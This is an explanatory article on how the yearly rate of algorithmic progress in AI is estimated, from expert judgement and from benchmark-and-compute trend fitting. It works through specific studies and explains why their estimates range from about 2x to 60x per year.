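# Estimating the rate of algorithmic progress in AI: expert judgement and benchmark trends

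## What is the rate of algorithmic progress, and why do forecasts need it?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the fall over time in the computation developers need to train a system to a fixed level of capability. Developers achieve it with better network designs, training procedures and data. Forecasters usually state its rate as a factor per year. At 3x per year, a developer can match today's model a year from now with a third of the computation.

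Some forecasters ask experts to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress, and others fit a trend to records of models' test scores and the computation used to train them. These estimates have differed several-fold. Because progress compounds from year to year, a difference of that size can shift a predicted date by years and sometimes decades.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which counts compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs to progress. Algorithms and data are hard to separate because filtering junk out of the training text, like improving an algorithm, lets a developer reach a given score with less compute. For that reason Anson Ho, writing in the newsletter of Epoch AI,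 a research institute that tracks trends in AI, prefers the name "software progress", and he suspects that better data may account for most of the gain. The older name, "algorithmic progress", is still in use and usually covers both algorithms and data.

### The picture behind the definition

Algorithmic progress can be shown on a graph with capability on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal axis, marked in powers of ten. With a fixed set of methods, models trained on more compute are more capable, and in the simplest version they lie along a straight rising line. When researchers find a better method, the whole line shifts left, because every level of capability now needs less compute. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain. If the old methods need 10^24 FLOP to reach some level and the new ones need 2.5 × 10^23, the gain is fourfold.

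A developer who still uses 10^24 FLOP after the shift reaches a level of capability that would have required 4 × 10^24 FLOP with the old methods. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained since a chosen base year. Suppose capability is k·log10(F) + b, where F is training compute, k is the slope of the line and b represents the quality of the methods. Raising b by Δ then increases capability as much as multiplying F by 10^(Δ/k).

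*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applied this way of counting to image recognition. OpenAI, which published the work, compared the method to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012. Like a price in real dollars, a figure for effective compute means little without a base year.

The picture is simplified in two ways. It assumes that the old and new lines are parallel, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that some innovations save a larger factor of compute in large training runs than in small ones. It also usually counts only the final training run, leaving out earlier experiments and failed attempts.

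### Units

Authors report the rate in several units, which are easy to convert. Let T be the doubling time, the number of months in which algorithmic progress alone doubles effective compute. (The compute needed for a fixed capability halves in the same time.) The yearly factor is then 2^(12/T). The base-10 logarithm of that factor, 3.61/T, is the rate in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, or OOM per year.

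| Doubling time | Factor per year | OOM per year | Factor over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7x | 0.23 | about 13x |
| 8.4 months | 2.7x | 0.43 | about 140x |
| 3.6 months | 10x | 1.00 | 100,000x |

Hernandez and Brown estimate a doubling time of 16 months for image recognition. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates 8.4 months, which many writers round to 3x per year. Anson Ho's more recent personal guess is 10x per year. The last column shows why the choice among these estimates matters much more than the doubling times first suggest.

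Some economists use a continuous growth rate instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, gives the 8.4-month doubling time as 0.99 per year (ln 2 × 12/8.4). This is equivalent to multiplying by e^0.99, or about 2.7, each year, rather than growing by 99%.

### How the rate enters a forecast

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two factors in the cost of AI performance. The number of operations a dollar buys depends on the hardware, and the performance those operations produce depends on the algorithms. Improving either makes a given level of performance cheaper. Both contributed to the fall in the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

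A compute-based forecast estimates how much training compute a target capability would need with the methods of a base year, and then when effective compute will reach that amount. Effective compute is the product of spending, hardware efficiency and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year add. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses annual growth rates of 2.5x for spending, 1.5x for hardware and 3x for algorithms. Their product is 11.25x, which the paper rounds down to 10x, or one OOM per year. In OOM per year, the three rates are 0.40, 0.18 and 0.48, so algorithmic progress contributes the most.

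The forecast date depends more on the rate of algorithmic progress when spending and hardware grow more slowly. Suppose the target is five orders of magnitude of effective compute away. At Genewein and colleagues' rates for spending and hardware, reaching it takes 6.2 years if algorithms double effective compute every 16 months, 5.0 years if they double it every 8.4 months, and 3.2 years if they increase it tenfold every year. If spending stopped growing but algorithmic progress somehow continued at the same rates, it would take about 12, 8 and 4 years.

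The other terms are also less uncertain. Training compute, which combines spending and hardware, grows about 3.5x a year according to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), 4x according to Genewein and colleagues, and 5x for the most compute-intensive models according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These estimates span less than 0.2 OOM per year, whereas Anson Ho's 80% interval for the algorithmic rate runs from 2x to 50x, a span of 1.4 OOM.

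Some forecasting models let users set the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* starts from 0.4 OOM per year, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. It then applies a "domain transfer multiplier", because progress towards far more general systems may not match the pace of progress in image recognition. That multiplier is a judgement, so even a forecast based on a measured trend may depend partly on expert opinion.

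### Rates that are easy to confuse

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes two quantities that are both called algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the efficiency gain available to developers who are raising the highest capability. On the graph, catch-up progress is the horizontal distance from the first model at a given height to later models that reach the same height with less compute. Frontier progress happens at the top edge of the graph, where there is no earlier model to compare against. The two rates would be equal if the lines really were straight and parallel and developers learned nothing from each other's models.

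Catch-up is fairly easy to measure from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it depends on a counterfactual. Comparing the methods of 2019 with those of 2012 would ideally involve knowing what an elite team in 2012 could have done with vastly more compute, which Hernandez and Brown concede nobody can observe. They mention a substitute, in which able physicists and mathematicians who do not know modern methods would work on the problems without access to modern results, but note that it would be very expensive. Researchers usually train models of several sizes with the old methods instead, and extrapolate their performance to larger scales.

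Catch-up can be expected to run faster than progress at the frontier, because a follower can train a small model on the outputs of a large one that already has the capability (distillation) and knows that the goal is reachable. But Scher points out that better methods matter more at the frontier if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns there. The evidence so far suggests that the two rates do differ. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. Below the frontier, they find that the compute needed for one modest score fell 50-fold among major developers in about two years.

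The right rate depends on the forecast. Someone predicting when a capability will first appear needs the frontier rate, and someone predicting how soon smaller companies or hostile groups could train the same thing needs the catch-up rate. Pilz and colleagues, who measure in dollars, call the corresponding consequences the performance effect and the access effect, respectively. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that the extra compute 2020 methods would need to match 2024 models may differ from the compute 2024 methods save in matching 2020 models, though people often quote one as if it were the other.

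The price of running a model is also a separate quantity. A model is trained once, but each answer it gives uses more compute (inference). Prices for a fixed test score have dropped quickly, but Genewein and colleagues attribute the drop partly to competition between sellers and better ways of serving many users at once, as well as to hardware and algorithms. Cheaper training also doesn't guarantee cheaper use. In Scher's comparison of two Qwen models, Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But it was more expensive to run, because it cost about as much per token (a word or piece of a word) and used many more tokens in its answers.

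### What counts as the same capability

All these definitions hold capability fixed, which in practice means holding a test score fixed, so the rate depends on the test. OpenAI's summary of Hernandez and Brown's work reports that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set the standard in 2012, fell 44-fold over seven years. For translating English into French, it fell 61-fold over three years. Efficiency therefore doubled around every 16 months on the first task and about every six months on the second.

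Estimates also depend on the chosen score. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy threshold makes algorithms look unimportant, because early developers could reach it just by using more compute. In image recognition, changing the threshold can change the estimated halving time by a factor of ten, a larger spread than most disagreements between experts and trends. Estimates also depend on which stages of training they count. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out post-training, the later tuning that turns the model into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason at length.

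Models also reach the top of most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) within a few years or even months, after which the scores no longer separate a good model from a better one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. Its statistical model assigns each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests. Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Ho and colleagues accept that no single number really captures what a model can do, and chose one for simplicity. The index makes it possible to measure long trends, but people still have to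 choose which benchmarks to include.

### Two sources for the number

A benchmark trend estimate starts from a table of models with their scores, training compute and release dates. The analyst calculates how much of the rise in scores can be explained by growth in compute and attributes the remainder to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output left over after accounting for inputs. The remainder also includes the effects of anything the analyst did not measure, such as better data and deliberate tuning to the tests. A major advantage of this approach is that other people can check the table and rerun the calculation, although developers often keep the training compute of their best models secret.

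Expert elicitation is a set procedure for asking people with relevant knowledge or forecasting skill for a number or a probability distribution. The respondents may be AI researchers, staff of AI companies or superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). Insiders may know of methods and training runs that are missing from public data. But they have often read the published trend estimates, so their agreement with a trend is weaker confirmation than it looks.

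The value of an answer depends largely on the question. Some questions ask for a forecast of a measured quantity. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026, the least compute needed to train a model that reaches 65 on a named index would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval from a tenth of that to ten times as much. A reader replied with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and a narrower interval. After that date, anyone with the index and the compute estimates can score both forecasts.

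Other questions are about a past or present rate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year", a remark that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists alongside two measured estimates. Anson Ho's tenfold guess also answers this kind of question, and he warns that his answer might change from one day to the next. No later event can settle such guesses, so researchers can only check them against the same imperfect records that the trend estimates use.

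A third kind of question is how much AI tools have sped up people's own work. The answers are estimates of uplift, here meaning the factor by which the tools raise one person's output. Forecasts of AI research sometimes treat uplift as a clue to the rate of algorithmic progress, but it is a different quantity. In the *AI usage survey* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Later that year, Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of up to twelvefold in informal polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because a faster individual does not make a whole company faster by the same factor.

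## How is the rate computed from benchmark records?

Analysts compute a rate of algorithmic progress from benchmark records in two main ways. They can pick a level of performance and track how the least compute needed to reach it changes from year to year, or they can fit an equation to many models, with one term for compute and another for release date, and compare the two terms. The best-known results of both kinds come from models released between 2012 and 2023, so they describe past rather than current progress. Work from late 2025 applies the equation-fitting approach to a scale that combines many benchmarks.

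### Following a fixed threshold

Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy as their threshold. The copy of AlexNet that they trained reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning that the correct label was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They then trained later networks from scratch, mostly using published code, and counted the compute each one needed to match AlexNet. The count is a product of three numbers:

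compute to threshold = operations per image × images per pass × passes over the training data

Every pass covers the same 1.28 million images, so that number cancels out when comparing two networks. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image, and 90 × 0.77 is 69.3. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion, and 4 × 0.39 is 1.56. Dividing 69.3 by 1.56 gives the 44-fold reduction in compute.

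| Network | Passes needed | Operations per image (billions) | Saving relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | 1x |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3x |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 0.57 | 11x |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 24 | 0.14 | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 0.14 | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 0.39 | 44x |

The table contains only the record holders, the networks that matched AlexNet's accuracy with less compute than any before them. It excludes networks such as VGG-11, which was more accurate than AlexNet when fully trained but needed 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

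The doubling time is the length of the period divided by the base-2 logarithm of the saving. A 44-fold saving is 5.46 doublings, which over 84 months is one doubling every 15.4 months. Hernandez and Brown give the figure as 16. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the same work, says that Moore's law, the historical doubling of hardware efficiency every two years, would have produced an 11-fold gain over the same period.

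Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell by a factor of 25. Hernandez and Brown multiply these figures to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They call this part of their work more speculative because it applies a rate from one image-recognition task to very different systems.

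The threshold method needs only two training runs, as long as someone knows when the newer model matched the older one. For translation, Hernandez and Brown learned this without retraining either model. The developers of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, told them that it had matched an older system about 20% of the way through its training. The older system had used 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP and the transformer's full run had used 3.3 × 10^18, so dividing 4.0 × 10^19 by 0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18 gives the 61-fold saving.

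But two runs close together in time can produce an absurdly fast rate. OpenAI retrained its system for playing the video game Dota 2 and, two months after the original, matched its performance with a fifth of the compute. This implies that efficiency doubled every 25 days. Hernandez and Brown put this result in a separate category because it came from one research group over a short period, whereas the image-recognition trend reflects the work of a whole field.

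The method also assumes that the training runs are a fair comparison, but small choices in training can change the measured gain. Many of the networks first passed the threshold at the 31st pass, when the training schedule cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) tenfold. Lowering the learning rate gradually often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The measured gain is just as sensitive to the baseline. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x. The effect on the rate is much smaller, since 30x over seven years is still a doubling every 17 months.

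To check the choice of threshold, Hernandez and Brown repeated the comparison at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a network from 2015, and reported a doubling time of 17 months. But their table lists a tenfold saving over four years, which implies a doubling time of about 14 months. Both rates are similar to the rate at AlexNet's level.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" argues that 44x is probably too low as a measure of all algorithmic progress in image recognition. The count starts when a system first reaches the threshold, so it leaves out the progress that made the threshold reachable. The paper gives an example from the board game Go, where scaling up an earlier method to match AlphaGo, the first program to beat top professionals, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. No one would run that experiment, so the saving doesn't appear in the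 records.

### Fitting an equation to image-recognition records

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* reports that the compute required to reach 60% top-1 accuracy (where only the network's best guess counts) halves every 7.7 months, but the compute required to reach 88% halves every 0.67 months. Erdil and Besiroglu wanted a rate that did not depend on one threshold, so they fitted a single equation to the published results of many networks at every level of accuracy.

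The records came from an extended version of an existing dataset of 124 vision models. Few papers report the compute used in training, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it. For some models they counted the operations in one pass through the network and multiplied that by the number of training examples and passes. For others they multiplied training time by the number of chips and the chips' top speed, then by the share of that speed used, which they often assumed to be 30%.

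Their equation has two parts, one for compute and one for data:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(data)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. C is effective compute and D is effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. The formula multiplies the two fractions, so a network with plenty of compute but too few training images will still do badly.

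The doubling time comes from comparing two coefficients. The fitted value of α_year is 0.159, so each year of better algorithms adds 0.159 to C. The fitted value of α_compute is 0.154, so doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. Algorithms therefore need 0.107/0.159 = 0.67 years, about 8.1 months, to contribute as much as a doubling of compute. In general:

doubling time in years = ln 2 × α_compute / α_year

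The published doubling time is slightly longer, at 8.95 months, because it is an average over repeated fits. Erdil and Besiroglu bootstrapped the estimate by drawing random samples from their dataset, refitting the equation to each and averaging the doubling times. Samples with a small α_year give very long doubling times, which pull the average up. The 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.40 months, equivalent to 10x down to 1.4x per year, and includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

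The fit suggests that better algorithms mainly reduced the need for compute. The coefficient for progress in using data, β_year, is only 0.019, and its interval includes zero. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate how much of the improvement between particular pairs of networks came from algorithms. The estimate depends on the order in which they swap in the newer algorithms, compute and data, so they average over all possible orders (a technique from game theory called Shapley values). Algorithms account for 25% to 71% of the improvement, depending on the pair.

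The equation assumes that algorithms improved at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu say they chose this assumption because their records contain too few models from the early years to estimate a separate rate for each year, and that it should not be read as a finding. They also added mild starting assumptions to keep the coefficients from becoming unrealistically large, because even with a constant rate, quite different sets of coefficients matched the records almost equally well.

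They also left out re-implementations of older networks, whose reported performance they considered unreliable, and networks designed by automated search. Hernandez and Brown had relied on both kinds, and the second exclusion would seem to rule out EfficientNet, the last point in the 44x series. The two studies therefore measure rather different collections of networks, although they cover the same test and much the same period.

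### Extending the equation to language

*Algorithmic progress in language models* applies the same idea to models that predict text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measure performance by loss, a score for how poorly a model predicts the next token, where lower is better. They start from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α_param + B / D^β_data

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third as D grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is never perfectly predictable.

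This law describes models built with one fixed set of methods. To add algorithmic progress, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues treat a model from a later year as if it had more parameters and more data than it really does:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. N_eff and D_eff are the effective parameters and effective data, and α′ and β′ are their yearly growth rates. Putting them in place of N and D gives the augmented scaling law:

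L = E + (A / N^α_param) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β_data) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

where α_year is α_param × α′, and β_year is β_data × β′. The doubling times for effective parameters and effective data then take the same form as the one for vision:

T_N = ln 2 × α_param / α_year

T_D = ln 2 × β_data / β_year

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The growth rate of effective compute is therefore the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. In terms of doubling times, 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

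The fitted doubling time is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3x to 1.8x per year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues checked the formula by directly calculating how much the loss falls when compute doubles, then how long algorithmic progress takes to reduce it by the same amount. This gave 8.6 months.

This approach needs far more records than the threshold method. The researchers collected over 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests, all evaluated on Wikipedia text or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Only about 231 had a usable loss, date, parameter count and dataset size. The researchers then removed about 50 more by keeping at most three models per paper, so that papers with many similar models would not make the estimate look more certain than it was.

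Computing the rate also involves choosing an equation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried about 90 versions, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Their preferred version drops E, which they could not estimate precisely from the records, and gives each benchmark its own A and B. When they pool the ten versions that predicted best, the median is 7.8 months, but the interval widens to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. The wider interval arguably reflects the uncertainty better, because no one knows which equation is right.

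The hardest problem is that compute and algorithms improved together. If every later model is both larger and better designed, many different ways of dividing the credit fit the records about equally well. Adding more models helps only if some of them break the pattern, such as small models with new methods. The problem is easier to see in smaller samples. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used only non-transformer models, about half of the total, their central estimate of the doubling time was similar, at 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, and a negative doubling time would mean that algorithms were getting worse.

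The smooth trend averages over at least one jump, the introduction of the transformer. "Algorithmic progress in language models" includes a separate term for transformers and estimates that switching to them reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). On a logarithmic scale, this is about a fifth of all the progress the paper measured over nine years. The paper also tested whether the rate changed, by comparing doubling times before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Only the 2017 split showed a pronounced difference, with faster progress afterwards, and the paper does not treat this as strong evidence of an acceleration.

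Extended over the whole period from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that algorithmic progress was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute would have grown about 22-billion-fold. But Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues point out that their records contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold saving. The 22,000-fold figure is the product of many smaller gains, and it may not be possible to combine them all in a single small model.

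### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Prediction loss is available for old and new models alike, but it is some distance from what people use models for. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, uses its combined scale of 38 ordinary benchmarks instead. Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that the score of a model on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

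Each benchmark has a slope as well as a difficulty. The slope describes how quickly scores rise as models improve, and it is steeper when the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard than when they range from easy to hard.

Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate the capability of the original GPT-4 at 1.60 and that of GPT-5 at 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, the predicted scores are σ(4 × (1.60 − 2.1)), or 12%, for GPT-4 and σ(4 × (2.65 − 2.1)), or 90%, for GPT-5. On a much easier invented benchmark, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the predicted scores are 83% and 93%. The same difference in capability can therefore produce a small gap in scores on an easy test and a large gap on a harder one.

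A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The records consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho, Denain and colleagues exclude models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to link one benchmark to another.

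The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving the slopes. Ho, Denain and colleagues fix the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps updating, converts the results to a different scale that is easier to read. A capability of 2.65 in the paper and a three-digit score on the index are therefore the same kind of quantity in different units.

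On the paper's scale, the best available models improved by 0.55 units per year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The trend does not depend much on any one benchmark. When Ho, Denain and colleagues randomly dropped benchmarks and refitted the scale 100 times, the median rate was 0.54. They also checked whether companies had inflated the scale by tuning models to well-known benchmarks. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results the companies publish than on others, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

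Some models still do better or worse on particular benchmarks than their single capability score predicts. Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a test that involves identifying places from images. Gemini models show roughly the opposite pattern.

### From capability to a yearly factor

The capability scale is built without any information about compute or dates. To get a rate of algorithmic progress, Ho, Denain and colleagues bring in training compute, F, through the straight-line relation from the previous section:

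capability = k × log10(F) + b

As before, k is the slope of the line and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the gain is the same as from using 10^(Δb/k) times as much compute. This multiple is the yearly efficiency factor.

The formula divides by k because k measures how much capability increases with compute. If extra compute brings only small gains, matching a given improvement in algorithms takes a lot of compute. The choice of scale doesn't affect the result, because converting the paper's units to those of the index multiplies Δb and k by the same number.

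Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate k from families of models that share the same algorithms and data but differ in size. They had enough records for three such families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k is 0.387 per tenfold increase in compute. (The paper uses natural logarithms, where k is 0.168 and the factor is e^(Δb/k), which gives the same answer.) With k fixed, they calculate b for every model with a known training compute and find that it rises by 0.297 per year among the most capable models.

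Suppose a model trained on 10^25 FLOP has a capability of 2.000, and a model trained a year later on the same compute has a capability of 2.297. Reaching 2.297 with the older methods would take 0.297/0.387 = 0.77 more factors of ten of compute. Since 10^0.77 is about 5.9, the older methods would need about 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Algorithmic progress over that year therefore reduced the compute needed to reach 2.297 by a factor of about 6.

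The implied growth in training compute provides a rough check on this estimate. If the best models gain 0.55 units per year and algorithms supply 0.297, compute has to supply the remaining 0.253. At 0.387 units per tenfold increase in compute, that requires training compute to grow about 4.5x per year, which is within the 3.5x to 5x range that other sources report. The samples behind the two trends are not identical, so the agreement is encouraging but not decisive.

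The uncertainty is very large, and most of it comes from k. Estimating k from LLaMA 2 gives a rate of 4x per year, while estimating it from LLaMA 3.1 gives 20x. A lower k means that less of the past improvement is attributed to compute, which makes Δb larger, and that each unit of Δb corresponds to more compute. Both effects raise the estimated rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

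They also tried several other ways of fitting the same records:

| Method | Yearly factor | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the three LLaMA families, most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x across families |
| Same k, models with the highest b at release | 9x | 3x to 40x across families |
| k from all models together, most capable models | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x (95%) |
| Ordinary least squares on compute and release date | 20x | 7x to 40x (95%) |
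| Direct observation within capability bands | 10x (median) | 2x to 400x (range) |

Estimating k from all models together uses many more records, but it has a known bias. Later models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so fitting one line to all of them counts some of the algorithmic gain as an effect of compute. This makes k too high and the yearly factor too low.

Ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, avoids that particular bias by including the release date alongside compute:

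capability = k × ln(F) + b × (years since the first model)

The fitted b is 0.37 units per year (95% interval 0.29 to 0.46), and the yearly factor is about 20x. But the regression has to separate two quantities that rose together, as in the 2024 work on language. Including the date raises the estimate from around 3x to around 20x, even though the records are largely the same. The narrow intervals around both figures are therefore misleading, because each is calculated as if its equation were correct.

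Direct observation applies the threshold method again, this time to the combined scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues took a band of capability 0.3 units wide, found the first model in it, and then tracked each later model in the band that used less compute than any before it. If there were at least three such models, they fitted a line through them. They did this for ten overlapping bands. Two bands gave 300x and 400x per year, three gave 2x or 3x, and the median was about 10x. They reported the range of estimates but no confidence interval for the median.

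The method doesn't require an estimate of k, but its results depend on just a few models in each band and on the gaps between their release dates. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. Ho, Denain and colleagues consider these direct estimates less reliable than their main result and use them mostly as a sanity check.

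All these fits need estimates of training compute. The main fit excludes models known to be distilled, because their training compute doesn't include the compute used for the larger model they were distilled from. Companies don't always disclose distillation, so some of the remaining models may have benefited from it. Including the known distilled models changes the central estimate only slightly, to about 5x.

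The fits also assume steady progress, which the capability records give some reason to doubt. A line with one bend, fitted to the best models, has a slope of 0.35 units per year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. The faster rise could reflect better algorithms, since the first reasoning models came out later that year, but the procedure for finding bends is not very reliable. In simulations with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

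The most important assumption for forecasts may be that k stays the same. If new methods raise k, the old and new lines are no longer parallel, and no single yearly factor describes both small and large training runs. Testing this would require leading models trained with very different amounts of compute, and Ho, Denain and colleagues did not have enough of them.

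## Why do benchmark estimates range from about 2x to 60x a year?

Estimates for language models range from about 2x to 60x a year. Some of the spread is uncertainty, but much of it arises because the estimates measure different things, which people who quote the range rarely separate. *The Closing Window* (2026), on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3x to 60x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly 2x to 6x, from a single 2024 study. The difference matters for regulation because if a government limited training runs to 10^26 FLOP and kept lowering the limit to cover equally capable models, it would fall to 10^24 in about four years at 3x a year, but in little more than one year at 60x.

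Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, add an estimate that uses METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. The table compares this estimate with the other main ones.

| Estimate | Factor per year | Interval | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1x | none given | Pre-training experiments, extrapolated to the compute of notable models, 2012–2023 |
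| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x (95%) | Pre-training loss, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | 1.9x to 37x (95%) | METR time horizon |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5x | none given | Gains shared by all developers on one benchmark, 2022–2025 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6x | 2x to 50x (95%, across model families) | Combined scale of 38 benchmarks |
| Scher, median | 16x | 2x to 200x (80%, around his overall guess of 20x) | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 |
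| Scher, weighted mean | 57x | as above | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 |

Mertens and colleagues report a 7.5-fold gain over their whole sample, which works out to 3.5x a year because the midpoints of their first and last periods are about 20 months apart. The interval for the 2024 study may also be too narrow. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the study, later recalculated the interval for Epoch AI with updated data and got 1.5x to 64x around the same central estimate.

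### Catching up with a score that another model has reached

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published Scher's estimate in December 2025. Scher measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of 13 score levels, he fits a line through the models that reached at least that score with less training compute than any earlier model that did so. Ho, Denain and colleagues used a similar method within bands of capability.

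| Score level | Record-setting models | Reduction in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16x |
| 10 | 3 | 70x |
| 15 | 6 | 11x |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6x |
| 25 | 7 | 210x |
| 30 | 5 | 17x |
| 35 | 5 | 26x |
| 40 | 6 | 16x |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000x |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1x |
| 55 | 2 | 11x |
| 60 | 2 | 5.7x |

The level of 65 has only one record-setting model, which is too few to calculate a rate. The median rate for the other twelve levels is 16x a year. The better-known figure of 60x is a weighted mean of the slopes (57x before rounding). Scher chose the weights by judgement and gave no weight to levels of 50 and above, where he had very few models.

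The weighted mean depends heavily on the level of 45. Removing that level and keeping the other weights unchanged lowers the mean to 25x. Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45, in February 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less estimated compute. As Scher says, algorithms did not improve tenfold that week. Grok 4 and GPT-5 are a similar pair, and their release a month apart implies a rate of 5^12 a year if taken literally. When Scher adds models with less certain compute estimates, including Grok 4, the rate at the level of 50 rises to 2.65 × 10^16 a year.

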